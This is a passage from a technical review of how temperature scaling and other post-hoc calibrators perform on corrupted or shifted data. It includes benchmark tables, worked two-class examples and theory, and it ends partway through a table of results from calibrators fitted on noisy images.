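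### Temperature scaling on 80 corrupted test sets

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2019. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, fitted temperature scaling on held-out clean data, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) under 16 corruptions at five severities. For comparison, they tested deep ensembles of ten networks.

They report quartiles over the 80 corrupted sets. For example, an entry of 0.057 in a 25th-percentile row means that a quarter of the sets had an ECE of 0.057 or less.

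| Dataset and percentile | No calibrator | TS | Deep ensemble | Reduction with TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25th | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.035 (61%) |
| CIFAR-10, 50th | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.078 (61%) |
| CIFAR-10, 75th | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.108 (38%) |
| ImageNet, 25th | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.026 (46%) |
| ImageNet, 50th | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.030 (29%) |
| ImageNet, 75th | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.035 (21%) |

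Temperature scaling lowered every quartile of error on both datasets. On ImageNet, the amount of error it removed rose slightly as corruption increased, from 0.026 to 0.035. Its relative benefit still fell from 46% to 21%, because the remaining error grew from 0.031 to 0.129. On CIFAR-10, the absolute benefit tripled.

The last column is easy to misread because the quartiles in different columns need not belong to the same corruptions. Suppose there were three corruptions, with ECEs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 before TS and 0.12, 0.02 and 0.05 after it. Sorted, the ECEs after TS are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. Each is lower than the ECE of the same rank before TS, even though TS more than doubled the error on the first corruption. The quartiles show that the whole distribution of errors moved down, but TS may still have increased the error on some corruptions.

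TS also improved the other measures, but by smaller margins. On ImageNet, it lowered the median NLL from 2.91 to 2.84 and the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.726. (These Brier scores are sums over the classes, although the paper's formula divides by the number of classes.) The deep ensemble reached 2.45 and 0.667, partly because it was more accurate, and calibrators of this kind cannot raise accuracy.

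Deep ensembles did better than TS on every quartile except the mildest quarter of CIFAR-10 corruptions, where TS had the lower ECE. The ensembles' advantage grew with the size of the error. TS also did well on fully OOD inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, TS spread its probabilities over the classes more evenly than any other method they tested.

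### How the other calibrators compare

Two later studies add ETS and isotonic regression, and one of them also adds spline calibration. In 2020, Tomani and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. They rotated, sheared, shifted or zoomed the CIFAR-10 images, in most cases until accuracy was close to chance, and used the standard corruptions for ImageNet. They computed one ECE for each type of perturbation, pooling the predictions at all strengths (ten by their description, including no perturbation), and then averaged the ECEs across types. Their plain isotonic regression can change the predicted class and appears to be IROvA.

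| ImageNet network | None | TS | ETS | IRM | IROvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.142 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.074 | 0.132 |
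| MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.181 |

*Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that adjusts confidence to how unusual an image is, and tested standard calibrators as baselines. The paper used twelve networks and 18 types of corruption, with 5,000 clean calibration images for CIFAR and 12,500 for ImageNet. It computed a separate ECE for each corruption and severity and averaged them, which avoids the pooling problem. A sixth of the average comes from clean images, because it includes severity 0. The table shows eight of the twelve networks.

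| Network | None | TS | ETS | IRM | Spline | IROvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.153 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.137 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 0.305 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.179 |
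| ImageNet, BiT-M | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-WSL | 0.154 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.119 |

The numbers in the two tables are not directly comparable. The studies used different trained weights and averaged their results differently, and the uncalibrated Xception has an ECE of 0.205 in one table and 0.305 in the other. The ranking of the calibrators within each table is more informative.

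ETS is at least as good a default as TS on corrupted images. Across the 23 networks in the two studies, ETS had a lower ECE than TS on 15, a higher one on 4 and an equal one on 4. Most of the differences are small, and the large ones mostly favour ETS. On EfficientNet-B7, for example, TS made calibration worse, while ETS improved it slightly.

IRM did worse than TS on 19 of the 23 networks. Zhang and colleagues had found that IRM clearly beat TS on one of their networks with clean CIFAR-10 images. But in the 2023 tests, TS beat IRM on all three CIFAR-10 networks when corrupted images made up most of the average.

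Spline calibration also does less well against TS on corrupted data than on clean data. It beat TS on both networks that Gupta and colleagues tested on clean ImageNet images, but on corrupted data in the 2023 study it beat TS on only five of twelve networks and ETS on only three. On ImageNet, it beat TS on the three networks with extra pretraining data (BiT-M, ResNeXt-WSL and ViT-B) and did worse than TS on the other three. Its best result was on ResNeXt-WSL, a network pretrained on social media photographs with their hashtags as labels, where it reduced the ECE to 0.062, compared with 0.080 for TS and ETS.

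In 2025, Hekler and colleagues saw a similar change. On clean ImageNet images, IRM and the spline beat TS and ETS on all six of their networks. The difference narrowed as severity rose, and on a vision transformer at severity 5 the order reversed. A flexible curve can fit the details of a network's errors on clean images, but those details may differ on corrupted ones.

IROvA performed worst. It raised the ECE of ten of the thirteen ImageNet networks, and it did even worse on NLL. For the ResNet-50 in the 2020 study, it raised the NLL from 2.81 to 7.97, while TS lowered it to 2.65. As on clean images, much of the increase is because IROvA assigns rare classes a probability of exactly zero. With 12,500 calibration images, each ImageNet class has only about 12 positive examples. On the CIFAR datasets, where each class has at least 50, IROvA improved the ECE of nine of the ten networks.

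In the 2023 study, IRM had a worse Brier score than TS on ImageNet but a better NLL (by 0.12 on ResNet-152). This might mean the code did not rescale IRM's outputs to sum to one. If they summed to more than one on corrupted images, the NLL would be too low. The Brier score and ECE are therefore safer measures of IRM's performance here.

### Where temperature scaling did harm

Temperature scaling lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for 20 of the 23 networks in the two studies. It raised the average ECE for MobileNetV2 on ImageNet (from 0.063 to 0.143), EfficientNet-B7 (from 0.092 to 0.135) and ViT-B (from 0.038 to 0.042).

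The first two results come from pooled data, and in both TS also worsened the proper scores. MobileNetV2's NLL rose from 3.45 to 3.58 and its Brier score from 0.745 to 0.767. EfficientNet-B7's NLL rose from 2.51 to 2.54 and its Brier score from 0.621 to 0.634. These scores are a useful check because errors can cancel in pooled ECE. A network that is underconfident on clean images and overconfident on corrupted ones has a deceptively low pooled ECE, which can rise when the underconfidence is removed. Errors can't cancel in the proper scores, so their increase shows that TS did harm both networks, though it harmed EfficientNet-B7 less than the change in ECE suggests.

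The harm to ViT-B was negligible. Its NLL rose from 2.256 to 2.259, and its Brier score from 0.5809 to 0.5816. It was already well calibrated under corruption, with a lower average ECE than any of the other eleven networks achieved with any standard calibrator in the table.

An average over severities can also hide harm at the highest severities. On EVA, one of the newer, underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, TS improved calibration on clean images but raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. ETS, IRM and the spline also made EVA's calibration worse at both severities.

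The clearest failure of TS did not involve images. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To simulate a changing market, they replaced each categorical value with a random one with a fixed probability, and raised that probability step by step. TS made all three quartiles of the ECE worse:

| Percentile | ECE without TS | ECE with TS |
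|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 50th | 0.097 | 0.113 |
| 75th | 0.135 | 0.149 |

The Brier score and NLL also worsened at every quartile, with the median NLL rising from 0.79 to 0.83. Randomly replacing categories only crudely imitates a changing market, so the effect may differ in size on real advertising data. But the result shows that a temperature fitted on clean data can be harmful.

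In most of these cases, the most likely cause is that the network was underconfident on clean data. Fitting the calibrator then raised its confidence, which makes any overconfidence on corrupted data worse.

### Results at each severity in 2026

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. Their method sets the temperature for each prediction by how its confidence ranks among those in the calibration set, and they compare it with ordinary TS and isotonic regression. They fitted every calibrator on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested it on CIFAR-100-C, averaging the ECE over 15 corruptions at each severity. The network is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer design from 2020.

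| Severity | No calibrator | TS | Reduction with TS | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.108 | 0.094 | 13% | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 12% | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.168 | 12% | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 12% | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 11% | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 11% | 0.206 |

These results show the same trends as the older ones. TS lowers the average ECE at every severity. As severity increases, the reduction grows from 0.014 to 0.037, but the remaining error grows much faster. The error also varies widely between corruption types. At severity 5, the ECE after TS was 0.150 for brightness and 0.503 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

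The two studies disagree on how much TS helps. TS reduced the average ECE of the three CIFAR-100 networks by 31% to 66% in the 2023 study, but by only about 12% in Chakraborty and colleagues' study. The benefit in their study is already small on clean images, where TS normally works well, as it did on Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 ResNet. Chakraborty and colleagues' method reached an ECE of 0.023 on the same clean images with only one more parameter than TS. A single temperature may suit this network badly, or the optimiser may have stopped too early, as happened with the faulty code described earlier. If it did stop too early, the table understates what a properly fitted temperature would achieve.

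Isotonic regression gave stranger results. On clean images, it cut the ECE from 0.108 to 0.047. The mildest brightness change raised the uncalibrated network's ECE only slightly, to 0.112, but more than doubled the isotonic ECE, to 0.114. A fixed curve should give nearly the same results when the network's confidence and accuracy have hardly changed. As the brightness change grew from severity 1 to 5, the uncalibrated ECE rose to 0.170, while the isotonic ECE stayed between 0.114 and 0.136.

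One possible explanation is that the corrupted images were calibrated with a different curve from the clean images, and that this curve lowered confidence far too much. The network would then start out underconfident, and stronger corruption would at first bring its accuracy down towards its confidence. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each severity would show whether this happened.

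The isotonic column is weak evidence that isotonic regression is more robust than TS until someone repeats the test. In the 2023 study, IROvA had a higher ECE than TS on all twelve networks. The versions of isotonic regression may also differ, since Chakraborty and colleagues list it among the methods that preserve accuracy, and IROvA does not.

### Does post-hoc calibration fail under shift?

Papers often state that post-hoc calibration fails when the data change. Ovadia and colleagues write that it "can fail under even a mild shift in the input data", and Hekler and colleagues title a section "Post-hoc Calibration Fails Under Severe Distribution Shifts". The first 2020 study by Tomani and colleagues concludes that existing calibrators give highly overconfident predictions under shift.

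The claim that TS fails is right for strong corruptions, if "fails" means that the corrected confidence no longer matches the accuracy. After TS, a quarter of the corrupted ImageNet sets in the 2019 study still had an ECE of 0.129 or more. The claim has less support for mild shift. On the mildest quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the ECE after TS was at most 0.022, and Ovadia and colleagues conclude that TS is well calibrated for small shifts. Their advertising data are the main evidence that it fails under mild shift.

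If "fails" means that the calibrator leaves the network worse calibrated than it would be without one, the claim is wrong for most of the image networks in these tests. It is right for IROvA on ImageNet and for some networks that are underconfident on clean images. Even Hekler and colleagues, whose heading makes the broadest claim, report that calibrators still improved the calibration of their ResNet and vision transformer on naturally shifted images.

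For a network that is overconfident on clean images, the evidence favours keeping TS or ETS, since removing it would usually make confidence on corrupted images even less accurate. But a threshold chosen on clean data will let through more errors than planned on corrupted images. If a system accepts predictions with confidence above 0.9 because 95% of them were right on clean images, these results give no reason to expect the same accuracy in fog.

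## Why a correction fitted on clean data fails on corrupted data

A calibrator learns from clean images how often the network is right at each confidence score. Corruption changes these frequencies, and the calibrator cannot detect the change. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) notes that calibration depends on both the classifier and the data distribution, so a network can be calibrated on one set of images and badly calibrated on another.

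### One score, two accuracies

The central argument has three steps:

1. TS, ETS, isotonic regression and the spline all compute the corrected confidence from the network's outputs for a single image. Two images with the same outputs therefore get the same corrected confidence.
2. Suppose that the network is right on 84% of the clean images that produce a particular output, but on only 70% of the corrupted images that produce it.
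3. The calibrator can give only one number for that output. If it gives 0.84, it is correct for the clean images and 0.14 too high for the corrupted ones. If it gives 0.77, it is off by 0.07 on both, and any other number is off by more than that on one of them.

Write C for a correct prediction, S for the network's output and q(s) for the corrected confidence at output s. To match the accuracy at every output on both kinds of image, the calibrator needs

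$$P_{\text{clean}}(C\mid S=s)=q(s)=P_{\text{corrupted}}(C\mid S=s)$$

This is possible only if the two accuracies are equal at every output that both kinds of image produce.

Calibration concerns the confidence a model reports, so a calibrator can hide differences between clean and corrupted data by giving many outputs the same confidence. If a network were right on 80% of both the clean and the corrupted images, a constant confidence of 0.8 would be calibrated on both. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) allows for this by proving that if a classifier is calibrated in several environments, the average outcome at each reported confidence must be the same in all of them. A constant confidence doesn't solve the problem for corrupted images, because the network's overall accuracy is lower on them than on clean images.

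*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) created an extreme case with a question-answering model. The model's answers were 90% correct on the calibration set and 10% correct on the test set. The temperature fitted on the calibration set was low, which suits a model that is nearly always right, and it did not transfer to the test set.

In principle the damage can be larger still. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers, but its proofs apply to any score for a yes-or-no outcome. One proof uses two datasets, each with half its scores at 0.25 and half at 0.75. In the first, the answers are right at those rates. In the second, the rates are swapped, so answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 on both datasets, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 0.5 on the second.

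Unlabelled data can't guarantee that calibration is repaired. Suppose every new input looks the same and the true rate is either 0.25 or 0.75. A procedure without new labels must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

These are worst cases, and blur is unlikely to make a network's confident predictions less accurate than its uncertain ones. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) makes the more hopeful conjecture that, for calibration, the change in a model's confidences over a whole dataset can serve as a proxy for the shift itself. A calibrator that processes one image at a time cannot use that information.

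### Why unchanged labels do not help

Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Corruption fits this description fairly well, since it leaves the labels unchanged. It is tempting to conclude that the relation between score and accuracy also stays the same. That would follow if each score belonged to only one image, but many images share a score:

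$$P(C\mid S=s)=\int P(C\mid x)\,p(x\mid S=s)\,dx$$

Under covariate shift, the chance that the network is right about a given image x is the same in the clean and corrupted datasets, but the mix of images that receive the score s changes. For example, the network might give a score of 0.84 both to sharp photographs of unusual animals, which it gets right 84% of the time, and to noisy photographs of ordinary animals, which it gets right 70% of the time. If the clean set contains only the sharp photographs and the corrupted set contains mainly the noisy ones, accuracy at that score is lower on the corrupted set, even though accuracy on each type of photograph is the same.

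The relation between confidence and accuracy would hold under any covariate shift if the network gave the true probability for every possible image, including corrupted ones. But training on clean images does not ensure that the network's probabilities are correct on corrupted ones.

Afrin and Shihab prove that under covariate shift, one can compute a calibrator's loss on the new data from the old labelled data, by weighting each old example by how much more common it is in the new data. This works only if every new input could also have occurred in the old data, and a heavily corrupted photograph has practically no counterpart among clean ones. They had the same problem with text. A simple classifier could separate the old and new questions almost perfectly, the estimated weights were nearly equal, and weighting left the Brier score unchanged at 0.362.

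### The two-class example under corruption

The earlier two-class network had a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 0.90 on clean images, which gave T = 1.82. Suppose mild corruption reduces the gap to 3 and the accuracy to 0.70, and severe corruption reduces them to 2.5 and 0.55. Each error in the table is confidence minus accuracy.

| Images | Logit gap | Accuracy | Error without TS | Error with T = 1.82 | Reduction | T needed |
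|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.90 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 (100%) | 1.82 |
| Mild corruption | 3 | 0.70 | 0.253 | 0.139 | 0.114 (45%) | 3.54 |
| Severe corruption | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.374 | 0.248 | 0.126 (34%) | 12.5 |

The network's confidence falls as the images get worse, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 and then 0.92. With temperature scaling, it falls more, from 0.90 to 0.84 and then 0.80, but still much less than accuracy does.

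The relative benefit of TS shrinks while the absolute benefit grows, as in most of the benchmark results. As long as the scaled confidence is still too high, the absolute benefit is the amount by which TS lowers the confidence. That amount depends on the logit gap, not the accuracy. At T = 1.82 it is largest for a gap of about 2, so it grows as corruption shrinks the gap from 4 to 2.5. TS does not adjust for the accuracy, which keeps falling.

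Afrin and Shihab prove that if a calibrator's average confidence equals the accuracy on clean data, its calibration error on new data is at least the fall in accuracy minus the fall in average confidence. Under mild corruption, accuracy falls by 0.200 and average confidence after scaling falls by 0.061, so the bound is 0.139, which equals the error in the table.

For each row of the table, some temperature would make the network perfectly calibrated, so the formula is adequate and only the value of T is wrong. Real networks behave similarly. Minderer and colleagues computed the best temperature at each severity of ImageNet-C and found that it rises with severity for most families of networks. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treated clean ImageNet and its 75 corrupted versions as 76 separate datasets. A single temperature fitted to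 all of them gave good calibration on the pooled data but not on the strongest Gaussian noise, while a separate temperature for each dataset worked on every one. Luo and colleagues fitted temperatures with labelled images from the 15 corruptions at the highest severity and reached a median ECE of 0.029, just over a fifth of the value without recalibration.

In the worked example, a single curve could fit all three rows, because each kind of image has a different gap (4, 3 or 2.5). But a curve fitted only on clean images has no data at gaps of 3 or 2.5, so it has to extrapolate. Real corrupted images cause two problems. Some produce outputs that are rare or absent in the clean data, and others produce the same outputs as clean images but are classified less accurately. More varied calibration data can help with the first problem, but for the second, the fitted correction can only compromise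 between the accuracies on clean and corrupted images.

### How temperature scaling can do harm

Suppose a network is underconfident on clean images, with a logit gap of 1.5 and an accuracy of 0.90. Its confidence is 0.82, and the fit gives T = 1.5/ln 9 = 0.68, which raises the confidence to 0.90. If corruption then reduces the gap to 1 and the accuracy to 0.70, the confidence without TS is 0.731 and the calibration error is only 0.031. With T = 0.68, the confidence is 0.812 and the calibration error is 0.112. The NLL rises from 0.613 to 0.647. The corrupted images need a temperature of 1.18, which would lower the confidence, but TS raised it.

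A temperature below 1 raises every confidence, so it must increase the calibration error if the network is already overconfident at every score on the corrupted images. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so it can do harm only where the network is underconfident on those images, or where it lowers an overconfident score so much that the new gap below the accuracy is larger than the old gap above it. Corruption usually makes networks more overconfident, so harm is mainly a risk when the temperature fitted on clean data is below 1.

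Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below 1, can make it underconfident on clean images. Minderer and colleagues trained copies of EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing. Before calibration, the copies trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, and the best amount depended on the severity. With TS fitted on clean images, the copy trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Minderer and colleagues conclude that label smoothing only lowers confidence, which happens to suit a particular amount of corruption. When TS harms such a network, it does so by removing underconfidence that happened to offset the network's overconfidence on corrupted images.

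### Were the harmed networks underconfident on clean images?

For EVA, Hekler and colleagues' measurements on clean photographs show that the answer is yes.

The evidence for EfficientNet-B7 and MobileNetV2, which TS harmed in the 2020 study by Tomani and colleagues, is indirect. Minderer and colleagues found strong underconfidence in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family that includes a B7 network and was the only one they tested that had been trained with label smoothing. These networks have different weights from the B7 network that Tomani and colleagues tested, so the finding is only suggestive.

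Tomani and colleagues also fitted temperature scaling on noisy calibration images. The table compares the resulting NLLs on the same test images, which allows a stronger inference.

| Network | NLL without TS | T from clean images | T from noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.45 | 3.58 | 3.52 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.51 |

On noisy images, both networks had a lower NLL without temperature scaling (T = 1) than at the temperature fitted on clean images. This suggests that the clean temperature was below 1, which would mean that both networks were underconfident on clean images. The inference assumes that the noisy images needed a higher temperature than the clean ones, as they normally do. Because the NLL has a single minimum in T, any temperature below the clean value would then have given a higher NLL on the noisy images, so T = 1 must be above the clean value.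 Reporting the fitted temperatures would show whether this is correct.

ViT-B's scores changed too little to need an explanation. The advertising network that Ovadia and colleagues tested may have been underconfident on clean data, but this is still a conjecture.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the effect in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks to detect two conditions on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. All four fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82, so the networks were underconfident on X-rays from the original system. On the new X-rays, TS changed the ECE by at most 0.006, and the Brier score stayed the same in one case and rose by 0.001 to 0.005 in the other three. The average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four cases, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764. The paper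 treats this rise as its main warning, but any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The temperatures are also uncertain because the calibration set had only 202 images.

### How the other calibrators fail

The same argument applies to every calibrator that sees only the outputs, but each goes wrong in its own way.

ETS caps confidence and limits the loss from any single mistake. Both limits follow from its formula, so they hold on corrupted data too. The cap on confidence may explain why ETS did slightly better than TS on most corrupted test sets, but this is a conjecture.

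A ceiling on confidence can also increase the error on corrupted images. In the two-class example, ETS with t = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 on the scaled part and 0.2 on the uniform part gives every clean image a confidence of 0.90, as TS does. Under mild corruption, TS lowers the confidence to 0.84, but this ETS fit leaves it at 0.90 because the prediction is still close to the ceiling. The resulting error is 0.198 for ETS and 0.139 for TS.

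**Isotonic regression.** Isotonic regression can output probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which do more harm on corrupted data than on clean data. If the curve returns 1 for a range of scores and corrupted images in that range are classified correctly 80% of the time, the calibration error there is 0.20. When each class has its own curve, corruption also tends to lower the true class's score, so that class is assigned a probability of zero more often. These effects are inferred from how the method works, and they are consistent with the very high NLLs that Tomani and colleagues measured for it. The curve's flat steps may also be a problem because a score can fall a long way within a step without changing the corrected confidence. The size of this effect under corruption is an open question.

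In the spline of Gupta and colleagues, the 1,000 least confident of the 5,000 calibration images determine the lowest section of the curve. On an accurate network, that section may cover most of the range of possible confidences. Corruption moves many predictions into it, so the correction for a large share of corrupted predictions can depend on a small and atypical share of the clean images. The spline is also flexible enough that it may fit details peculiar to clean images. Either effect could explain why its advantage over TS shrinks on corrupted images, but both explanations are conjectures.

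Afrin and Shihab tested calibrators fitted on one kind of language task on another. Over 448 transfers between eight kinds of task, TS worsened the Brier score in 13% of transfers, isotonic regression in 33%, and Platt scaling, which adds only a constant to TS, in 34%. This fits the idea that more flexible calibrators carry over more of what is specific to the old data. But each calibrator was fitted on only 24 labelled examples, so ordinary overfitting probably explains part of the difference.

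### Confidence far from the training data

In the worked examples, corruption lowers the network's confidence too little. In theory, unfamiliar inputs can also raise it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. The proof runs as follows:

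1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in a single region.
3. In that region, the logits change in proportion to α, at a different rate for each class. The gap between the largest logit and the others therefore grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

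The result holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same linear function (apart from the constant) in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. TS can't prevent the effect, because a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by a fixed temperature. ETS caps the confidence, but it gives the maximum to inputs that should get the lowest confidence. Fixing this requires changing the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), for example, adds an extra class that receives the probability far from the training data.

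The theorem is weak evidence about corrupted photographs, though. Pixel values have a fixed range, so α cannot grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with shifted inputs, including CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-R. Predictions usually moved closer to a constant as the inputs moved further from the training data. For an ordinary classifier, that constant is roughly the share of each class in the training data, so confidence is low when there are many equally common classes. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's learned constants, such as bias terms, increasingly determined the output. They also found exceptions, such as images altered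 to fool the network.

A network's calibration can worsen on corrupted data even as its confidence falls. When Tomani and colleagues applied increasingly strong shear to CIFAR-10 images, every model spread its probabilities more evenly across the classes, but the ECE still rose because accuracy fell faster than confidence.

### An exact analysis for graph networks

For one simple kind of model, we can calculate exactly how a shift breaks calibration. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph (for example, papers linked by citations) by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

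The main result is for two equally common classes. Suppose that the logit follows a normal distribution with mean m for one class and −m for the other, and with variance s² for both. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a prediction with a logit of size t is correct are 2mt/s². With κ = 2m/s², this gives

$$\text{accuracy}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}},\qquad \text{confidence}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

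The model is calibrated if κ = 1, overconfident if κ < 1 and underconfident if κ > 1. The best temperature is 1/κ, and if the same κ applies to every node, no node-by-node correction can improve on that temperature. In the two-class example, after scaling by 1.82, κ is 0.51 under mild corruption and 0.15 under severe corruption.

The analysis also gives κ in terms of the shift itself. Let h be the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and let ρ be the strength of the class signal relative to the noise in the features. If the model is calibrated on the original graph and extra noise with γ times the original noise variance reaches the features, then

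$$\kappa=\frac{4h(1-h)\rho+1}{4h(1-h)\rho+1+\gamma}$$

With added noise, κ is always below 1, so noise always causes overconfidence. With h = 0.8, ρ = 1 and γ = 1, κ is 0.62 and the best temperature is 1.61. A change in the edges can cause either overconfidence or underconfidence. If h falls from 0.8 to 0.65, κ falls to 0.43, but if h rises to 0.9, κ rises to 1.61 and the model becomes underconfident.

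In simulations, the predicted temperatures differed from the best ones by 0.11 on average. Bahi also added noise to five real graphs. A temperature fitted on the original data lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on four of them but raised it from 0.145 to 0.206 on the fifth, roman-empire. Before noise was added, the model's confidence on roman-empire was 0.07 below its accuracy, so the harm from temperature scaling there fits the pattern of underconfidence on clean data. A single temperature fitted with labels from the noisy data brought the ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five graphs.

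The proofs assume a linear model, normally distributed features and many neighbours per node. In that model, noise spreads the logits out, so average confidence can rise as accuracy falls. Kang and colleagues found that the signals shrank instead in the image networks they examined. The formula for κ is therefore an analogy for corrupted photographs, but the distinction between a wrong temperature and a wrong formula still applies.

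The hard part was finding the right temperature without labels. Bahi's method estimates accuracy on the new graph from unlabelled data and sets the temperature to match. On a graph of Amazon products, it estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true value was 0.38, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

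## Refitting the calibrator on perturbed or multi-domain data

A temperature fitted only on clean images contains no information about corrupted ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, such a temperature barely changed one geospatial model's ECE under moderate simulated cloud (0.403 with it, 0.400 without). The simplest fix is to fit the same calibrator on different data. A practitioner can degrade the clean calibration images, collect labelled images from several conditions, or reweight the clean images to resemble unlabelled new ones.

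### Fitting on noisy copies

Tomani and colleagues degrade the calibration images with random noise. For a network with C classes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the clean calibration images, and choose ten target accuracies, evenly spaced from that value down to chance (1/C).
2. For each target, add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of every image. Adjust the variance of the noise until the network's accuracy on the noisy copies matches the target.
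3. Pool the ten sets of copies. Each copy keeps the label of its original.
4. Fit TS, ETS, isotonic regression or any other calibrator on the pool in the usual way.

This needs no new labels and no knowledge of the future corruption, but the even spacing is an assumption about how hard future images will be. A network that classifies 74.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly has an average accuracy of only about 37% on the pool.

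Tomani and colleagues justify Gaussian noise by analogy with the central limit theorem, arguing that a real shift combines many random changes whose sum should be roughly normal. The analogy is weak because fog or a new viewpoint changes neighbouring pixels together. A better reason to expect the method to work is that the calibrator uses only the network's outputs, so the noisy copies can look unlike foggy photographs as long as the network's accuracy at each output is similar on both.

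The choice of perturbation may still matter, through either its type or its strength. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, the same paper also fitted calibrators on images with speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed saturation. Fitted on these images, TS had an ECE of 0.102 on the test perturbations, compared with 0.053 when fitted on Gaussian noise and 0.158 when fitted on clean images. However, the algorithm had tuned the Gaussian noise to reach chance accuracy, which most of the test perturbations also reached. The lower ECE with Gaussian noise may therefore come from the strength of the noise rather than its type.

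### Gains and exceptions

These results are from 2020 and cover network designs from 2014 to 2019. Each cell gives the average ECE on perturbed test images, first with the calibrator fitted on clean images and then with it fitted on noisy ones.

| Network | TS | ETS | IRM | IROvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.158 → 0.053 | 0.152 → 0.057 | 0.167 → 0.044 | 0.176 → 0.049 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.049 → 0.050 | 0.064 → 0.041 | 0.072 → 0.041 | 0.142 → 0.037 |
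| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.045 → 0.093 | 0.047 → 0.075 | 0.051 → 0.047 | 0.122 → 0.029 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 0.068 → 0.060 | 0.042 → 0.031 | 0.076 → 0.101 | 0.130 → 0.101 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 0.085 → 0.047 | 0.074 → 0.058 | 0.132 → 0.049 |

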